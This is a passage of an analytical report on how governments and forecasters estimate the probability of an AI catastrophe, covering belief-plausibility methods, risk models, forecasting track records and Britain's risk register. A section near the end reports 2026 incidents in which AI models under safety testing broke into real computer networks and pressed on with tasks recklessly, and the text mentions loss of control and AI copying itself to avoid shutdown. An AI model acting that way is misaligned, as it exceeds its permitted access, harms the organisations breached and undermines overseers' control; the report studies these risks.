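| Almost wholly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Possible concerned forecaster | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

An informed expert and an ignorant expert could both answer 25% if asked only for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The informed expert has all the relevant evidence, most of which points away from catastrophe, while the ignorant expert has almost no evidence either way. A minister would want to know which expert was speaking, because further research could change the ignorant expert's view far more.

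Lohn chose the numbers for the sceptic and the concerned forecaster to match the probabilities the two groups gave at the start of the 2023 collaboration. These probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but the Belief is the same. People with these views would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree on the case against it and on how much remains unknown.

The scheme depends on some awkward choices. The ignorant expert's 25% is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003), so it would fall to 20% if N rose from 0.003 to 0.004. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which is also a reasonable convention, would leave the informed expert at 25% but move the ignorant one to about 50%.

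Combining experts' views is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the contradiction and gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Another, Yager's rule, counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

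Both rules assume that each expert contributes independent evidence. When people have read the same articles, their evidence is not independent, and Lohn recommends a form of averaging, which gives a result between their individual views. AI-risk experts mostly know the same arguments, so averaging is the safer choice.

Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, that analysts have less practice with them than with probabilities, and that the rules for combining them can give strange results. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach, has granted that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn knew of no study that had applied it to AI risk, so it is unclear which of his examples real forecasters resemble. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong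 the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. A government that refuses to give a probability could still answer those two questions.

### Numbers from causal models

Some researchers are trying to build the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. Their precedent is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. Its analysts broke the disaster into smaller events, such as the failure of a pump or a safety system, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Engineers now use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power.

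AI is harder to divide into parts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare modelling a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to harms in society and to record every assumption. Assessors then place each path in a broad band of likelihood, such as one spanning a tenfold range, because a single figure would imply too much precision. The British register's bands work on a similar principle.

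*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) seeks precise probability distributions, starting with cyber attacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Experts estimate these quantities first without AI and then with it, using AI systems' test scores as a guide. If AI doubled all four, the expected annual damage would rise sixteenfold. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are easier to check than verbal ones. For example, if damage stays flat, a forecast of a tenfold rise is clearly wrong, whereas it is hard to test a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

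Cyber attacks are common, so the model has some data to start from. Loss of control has never happened on a catastrophic scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also lacks an agreed catalogue of steps like the one security researchers have for cyber attacks. The paper, which Lohn co-wrote, draws on a workshop of 22 experts and identifies several weaknesses that apply to any model of this kind.

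Modellers usually assume that the steps to a disaster are independent. Suppose a disaster needs five things to go wrong, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all five is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always happen together. The truth for AI is probably somewhere between, because an AI system capable enough for one step is likely to be capable enough for others. Modellers could estimate how strongly each pair of steps is linked, but ten steps make 45 pairs, and there is little evidence about any of them.

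Modellers also cover only the scenarios they think of, so the workshop's participants suspected that many existing models give a lower limit on the risk. Both weaknesses would tend to make modelled estimates too low, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters' estimates to be too high.

The remaining weakness is that nobody can check the total. Insurers can test a flood model against flood records, but an AI catastrophe model is meant to help people avoid the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and seeing where they agree. Two models might give very different totals and still rank safety measures in the same order, which could be all a policymaker needs.

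*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) gives a simpler decomposition, with four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 25% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, which matches the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' median of 3% corresponds to a 42% chance of failure at each stage, and the concerned group's 20% for existential catastrophe corresponds to 67%. Moderate disagreement about each stage can therefore produce a roughly fiftyfold difference in the final estimate.

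Breaking a catastrophe into steps can be useful even without a numerical estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure might spread, escape intervention and destroy the means of recovery, but decline to estimate a probability. They stress that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious harm does not show that the harm would end in extinction.

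### What a missing number does

The main practical reply to evidential conservatism is that governments cannot avoid acting on some estimate. If they spend nothing on a danger, they act as though its probability were too low to justify spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, similarly argues that policymakers must assume something about where AI is heading, and can only choose whether to state the assumption openly so that others can test it.

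Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, showed how to work out the probability of a disaster implied by what a government spends to prevent it. According to the magazine Reason, he valued the harm from a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing the spending by the harm gives an annual probability of 1 in 500,000, and Posner thought the real chance was much higher. In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008), he argues that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters whose probability is very low or unknown.

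The division assumes that the money would remove the risk completely. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the implied probability would be 1 in 50,000. Governments also spend little for other reasons, such as doubt that the research would work. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Posner's book on catastrophe, critically examines Posner's claim that one cost-benefit method can assess risks as different as asteroids and bioterrorism.

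Under Posner's method, spending to reduce AI risk is worthwhile on almost any forecast. At $7 million a life, the death of 800 million people would cost $5.6 quadrillion. A programme that cost $1 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk would therefore be worthwhile at an annual probability as low as about 1 in 560,000. Even the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 65,000 a year, so using the concerned group's estimate instead would not change the decision. The decision would depend much more on whether the programme removed a tenth of the risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

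Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of reasoning as a trap and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up. If the loss is large enough, a guess of 1% can justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. They would prefer governments to ignore such guesses.

Their argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions and much weaker against an entry in a risk register. A likelihood band needs less justification than a ban because it does not take away anyone's freedom, and emergency planners can revise the band the following year.

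If a government ranks dangers by likelihood times impact, a danger with no likelihood estimate is left out of the ranking, which has the same effect on a budget as a score of zero. Something like this has happened with climate change, where some of the models the American government has used to price carbon emissions leave out extreme outcomes. RAND's advice to write plans once the evidence is adequate has a milder version of the same effect, because it delays plans for poorly understood dangers, however likely those dangers are.

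No study has directly tested whether readers also take a blank to mean "unlikely". Some may find phrases such as "deeply uncertain" alarming. Published numbers can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, thought her estimate of 15% made her an optimist about AI. They would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

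Critics of the lack of a probability for AI catastrophe can also point to what governments already do. British officials score the likelihood of terrorist attacks and of a nuclear miscalculation between other states, which has never led to a nuclear exchange. RAND's researchers published a very wide range for nuclear war, although they called its true probability unknowable. Someone wary of giving a number for AI can answer that terrorists have attacked many times and that the effects of nuclear weapons and several near misses are known, whereas the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe do not exist yet. That difference is a good reason to give a wider range for AI, but not to omit one, since the nuclear estimates show that an analyst can publish a range that covers nearly every possibility.

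### Disagreements about AI and about reporting

Some of the dispute is only about how to express ignorance. A RAND researcher who writes "deeply uncertain" and a superforecaster who writes 0.4% may have read the same papers and found them equally inconclusive. If a new discovery would alarm or reassure them equally, they disagree only about how to report their uncertainty. The choice between a single percentage, a band, and a pair of figures for Belief and Plausibility is also about reporting, as is the choice between publishing a weak number with a warning and publishing none. The forecasts of global or existential catastrophe, converted to five-year chances, span three bands of the British scale, as does the entry that officials have already published for a digital outage.

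Who should bear the burden of proof depends more on values than on evidence, since two people could accept the same probability and still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions are certain to do some harm. The Federation of American Scientists warns that waiting for definitive evidence may be dangerous.

Other disagreements are about the world and would remain whatever notation forecasters used. Sceptics and concerned forecasters expect different things from powerful AI systems, from governments that see warning signs and from societies under attack. Lohn thinks the two groups in the 2023 collaboration differed in this way. Judging by the reasons they gave, he would expect the concerned group to be highly certain that catastrophe will happen and the sceptics to be highly certain that it won't, so the example in which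 both have the same Belief probably does not describe them.

The hardest disagreement to classify is over whether theoretical arguments count as evidence. The concerned forecasters gave such arguments more weight than the sceptics did, and RAND's researchers sided with the sceptics. People who accept these arguments can base a probability on them, but those who reject them have almost no other evidence and may reasonably decline to give a number. Experiments can narrow this disagreement when an argument leads to a testable prediction about AI systems. One example is whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, which mattered to both camps in the 2023 collaboration.

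## The track records of governments and forecasters

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, and the first deadlines will do little to show which forecasters are more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of one by 2030 and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none happens by then, the two groups' scores will be almost identical. The available evidence is indirect and consists of forecasts about AI progress that have come due, official ratings of other dangers that later occurred, and changes of mind by people on each side.

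### The tournament's short-run questions

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy scores from the tournament. The tournament's 59 topics covered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers. The participants' clearest errors were about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
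|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On each one, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the combined evidence is probably closer in weight to one question than to four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate it.

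The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, against an actual 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have shared a general optimism about technology that happened to match the pace of AI.

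Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from luck. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters, expert or not, were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule.

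The institute also split the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. It found no consistent pattern, and every correlation was close to zero. The earlier link between low risk estimates and skill at predicting other people's views therefore does not extend to skill at predicting events. But accuracy on 38 questions, only some of them about AI, is a crude measure of forecasting skill, and the analysis could have missed a real but modest link. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

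An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI tests, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated it most. The predictions of Steinhardt and of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

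### The panel's forecasts so far

The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for its newer panel of AI experts, but some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked against what happened. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who has written that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, made this comparison in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

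| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
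| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row is the most informative. The panel made that forecast in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The forecasters had up-to-date information, yet they allowed eight months for an advance that took less than one month.

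Forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

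Todd took a side in the debate he is grading, and he chose the measures. He also records that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The forecasters' errors were about what AI systems can do, while their expectations about what would happen to society were right. This matters for catastrophe estimates because a forecast of mass death depends on both kinds of prediction.

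The forecasters have begun to correct themselves. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By the second survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters are no longer the group that always expects slow progress.

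### Shorter timelines

The most dramatic revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its members publicly grade their own predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed since then and that they felt somewhat more confident.

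Less than three months later, they moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

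Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Several cruder methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, also give dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

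The revision is serious evidence, but it rests heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, if AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it contributes a factor of only about 1.2. The group published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not firmly explain why its earlier model had failed. A forecaster who becomes more confident in August and then abandons the forecast in November was overconfident in August, whichever date proves right.

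Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

These dates do not measure the chance of catastrophe, since someone could expect AI to outperform every human researcher next year and also expect developers to keep it under control. Lifland and colleagues do not expect developers to keep control, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system pursue the goals people intend, but the METR estimate is not evidence for that judgement. The institute's panel gives a rough idea of how much the dates should matter. A reader who accepted the median expert's view of the danger and became certain of rapid progress would double the estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%, which would still leave AI in band 2 of the British scale. A reader who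 thinks 2027 is much more dangerous than the panel's rapid scenario would give a higher estimate.

### The pandemic Britain planned for

British officials had rated pandemics among the gravest dangers to the country for more than a decade before COVID-19. Their best estimate of the likelihood was 3–4% a year, based on four influenza pandemics in a hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), according to papers released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Over five years that is about 14–18%, within the 5–25% band where officials place pandemics today. A pandemic began in 2020, although the virus was not influenza.

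UK officials assessed two outbreak scenarios in 2014, 2016 and 2019, and neither matched the scale of COVID-19. One was an influenza pandemic that would make half the population ill and, in the 2019 version, kill 820,000 people. The other was a new infectious disease that would kill at most 200 people and make 2,000 ill. COVID-19 was a new infectious disease, but it killed roughly a thousand times as many people in the UK as officials had allowed for in that scenario, and about a quarter as many as in the influenza scenario.

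A second set of papers from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that officials based the small figure on the fatality rate and the number of contacts per patient in the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that a new infectious disease was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact, so the health department based its scenario on SARS alone.

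Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, called this a significant error. Her first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Some witnesses had described COVID-19 as a black swan, meaning a catastrophe nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She rejected this because earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had made a larger one foreseeable, though she did not claim that officials could foresee everything. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit at the time, told her that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

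In an assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials judged the risk of MERS spreading widely in Britain to be low, but noted that a new airborne disease could pass from person to person in a sustained way. They had no scenario for such a disease. Similarly, officials now discuss loss of control of AI, but the register has no entry for it. They also still use the method that failed for coronaviruses, having modelled the register's new digital failure scenario on the IT outage of 2024.

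Hallett also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that officials should give likelihood less weight when they decide what to prepare for, because some very unlikely events would do enormous damage. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, and two former chief scientific advisers told her that the focus on likelihood had been a mistake. On this view, the government needed a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic and could do without a good estimate of its likelihood, and the same could be true of AI.

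She also found that successive risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, received none, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Assurances that a danger is covered elsewhere are therefore worth checking, but for AI, outsiders cannot yet check what the technology department's unpublished register contains.

The precedent has limits. Hallett was investigating a failure, and an inquiry into a disaster that officials handled well would attract less notice. Pandemics also recur, so officials had a century of data on how likely they were, but they have no such data for AI. The UK government has since changed its practice. It replaced the old scenarios with more general ones in 2022 and says it has brought more outside challenge into its risk assessment. In its 2026 guide, it put a pandemic of an unknown "disease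 X" first among the highlighted risks.

### When the worst did not happen

British officials had also prepared for a far worse influenza pandemic than the swine flu outbreak of 2009. In the 2010 register, the UK government acknowledged that the outbreak was less severe than its worst-case scenario. It kept pandemics as the highest risk on the matrix and argued that one mild case did not make the next one less dangerous.

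That reasoning was sound, and events ten years later supported it. It also shows how hard it is to prove that an alarm was excessive. A milder outcome does not refute a worst-case scenario, just as a decade without an AI catastrophe would not refute a forecaster who gave one a 5% chance. Influenza plans may have done harm in 2020 by directing attention to the wrong virus, and a vivid AI scenario could similarly direct attention to the wrong threat.

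Officials rated the risk from MERS as low because the virus rarely spread beyond close contacts and health workers, and that rating has proved right. RAND had much weaker reasons for finding no compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years.

### Britain's 2023 scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science produced five scenarios for AI in 2030 for the 2023 summit. In the mildest, "AI Disappoints", systems are only slightly more advanced than the chatbots of 2023 and investors are looking elsewhere. In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems are in circulation, along with tools made for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may be so capable that nobody can evaluate it for every use.

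By late 2026, more than three years before the date the scenarios described, AI had already advanced beyond the mildest one. Systems were completing software tasks that take people many hours and were close to a full score on one of the hardest mathematics tests. The pressure on testing resembles the Knife Edge scenario, and the misuse resembles the Wild West scenario. The large economic changes in some of the scenarios have not happened. The office published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, less than halfway to the date the first set described.

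Officials gave the scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The scenarios did include what happened, while many superforecasters' forecasts barely did. But officials could add scenarios freely, whereas a forecaster who spreads probability over more outcomes has less left for each. Officials deserve credit mainly for taking rapid progress seriously enough to include it in 2023, when most forecasters considered it unlikely.

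### What the incidents of 2026 test

Several AI systems broke into real computer networks during safety tests in 2026. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, August; The Indian Express, September).

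These cases bear on all three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. The models had the capability to break in, they had access because of a human error, and they showed a propensity to continue when they should have stopped. They did not try to escape or resist being shut down. On Anthropic's account, the four cases fall short of the demonstration that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had said would change their minds.

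Attacks by people using AI also increased in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop in November 2026. It said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind. The government had expected easily available AI, especially open models, to help less sophisticated attackers, as it said in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The official view that AI worsens existing threats has been largely accurate about near-term harm.

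The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has forecast losses from cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of such losses to the FBI in 2025, twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion or $70 billion by 2031. The FBI's count for 2026 will be the first test of these forecasts, although it covers fraud of every kind, not only attacks that use AI.

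On another question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this, because the company had already released them. Under a slightly broader definition that included released models, the median forecast would have been years too late.

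None of the incidents reported in these accounts came near the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The incidents do make an event of that size easier to imagine, and some forecasters may reasonably raise their estimates for the next few years. But the incidents are only weak evidence about extinction. Evidence favors one side over the other only if that side expected it more, and both experts and superforecasters already thought serious AI harm was more likely than not. They disagree about whether such harm would grow into a global catastrophe.

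### Skill, knowledge, precedent and motive

The case for trusting superforecasters is that they earned the title through results rather than credentials. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that they make up about 1.5% of the people who volunteer for forecasting tournaments. Their pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for the pooled forecasts of ordinary forecasters (lower is better). But the paper also notes that tournament questions are well defined, unlike real problems. AI progress has been the superforecasters' weakest subject, and their low estimates of extinction in 2022 rested partly on doubt that powerful AI was near. That reason has weakened. They also doubted that even a very powerful AI would kill nearly everyone, which benchmark scores don't test.

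AI experts' knowledge of how the systems work seems to have helped them predict benchmark results, but they have still not been good forecasters of their field, as the 2054 date for a famous mathematics problem shows. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported an early survey of AI researchers, acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study. It suggested that AI experts might do better because progress in many technologies follows steady trends. AI progress did follow such trends, but the experts expected it to be slower than the trends implied. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also takes more than knowledge of AI, and the experts who volunteer for surveys about risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

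Precedent favours low estimates, since every prediction of the end of the world has failed so far. But a person who forecast no influenza pandemic in each year of the past century would have been right in 96 years and no use in the four when one began. The record for AI is too short to support any side. If the relevant period began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, four years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 53%, and the estimates in dispute are all far below that.

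It is hard to judge how much forecasters' motives distort their predictions. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in AI development in the same post in which they shorten their timelines, so a critic could suspect them of choosing alarming evidence. But in February the group had reported that progress was slower than it had predicted. Leaders of AI companies have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, but Todd finds that their predictions were only a little too early. What they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Although they had the strongest motive to exaggerate, they predicted capabilities more accurately than many people who had none. Nobody can check their statements about extinction in the same way.

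Governments have reasons to reassure the public. Hallett notes that politicians are tempted to deal with immediate problems and neglect ones that may never arrive. She found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Officials can also gain from raising alarm, since a grave risk helps a department win money, but the system she describes erred towards reassurance.

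The British government has published no probability for an AI catastrophe, so its calibration on that question cannot be compared with the forecasters'. But its record affects how much a reader should infer from the gap in the register. Before 2020, officials had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic because they had only one precedent and limited staff, and assumed the influenza plan would be enough. None of these reasons was evidence that such a pandemic was unlikely.
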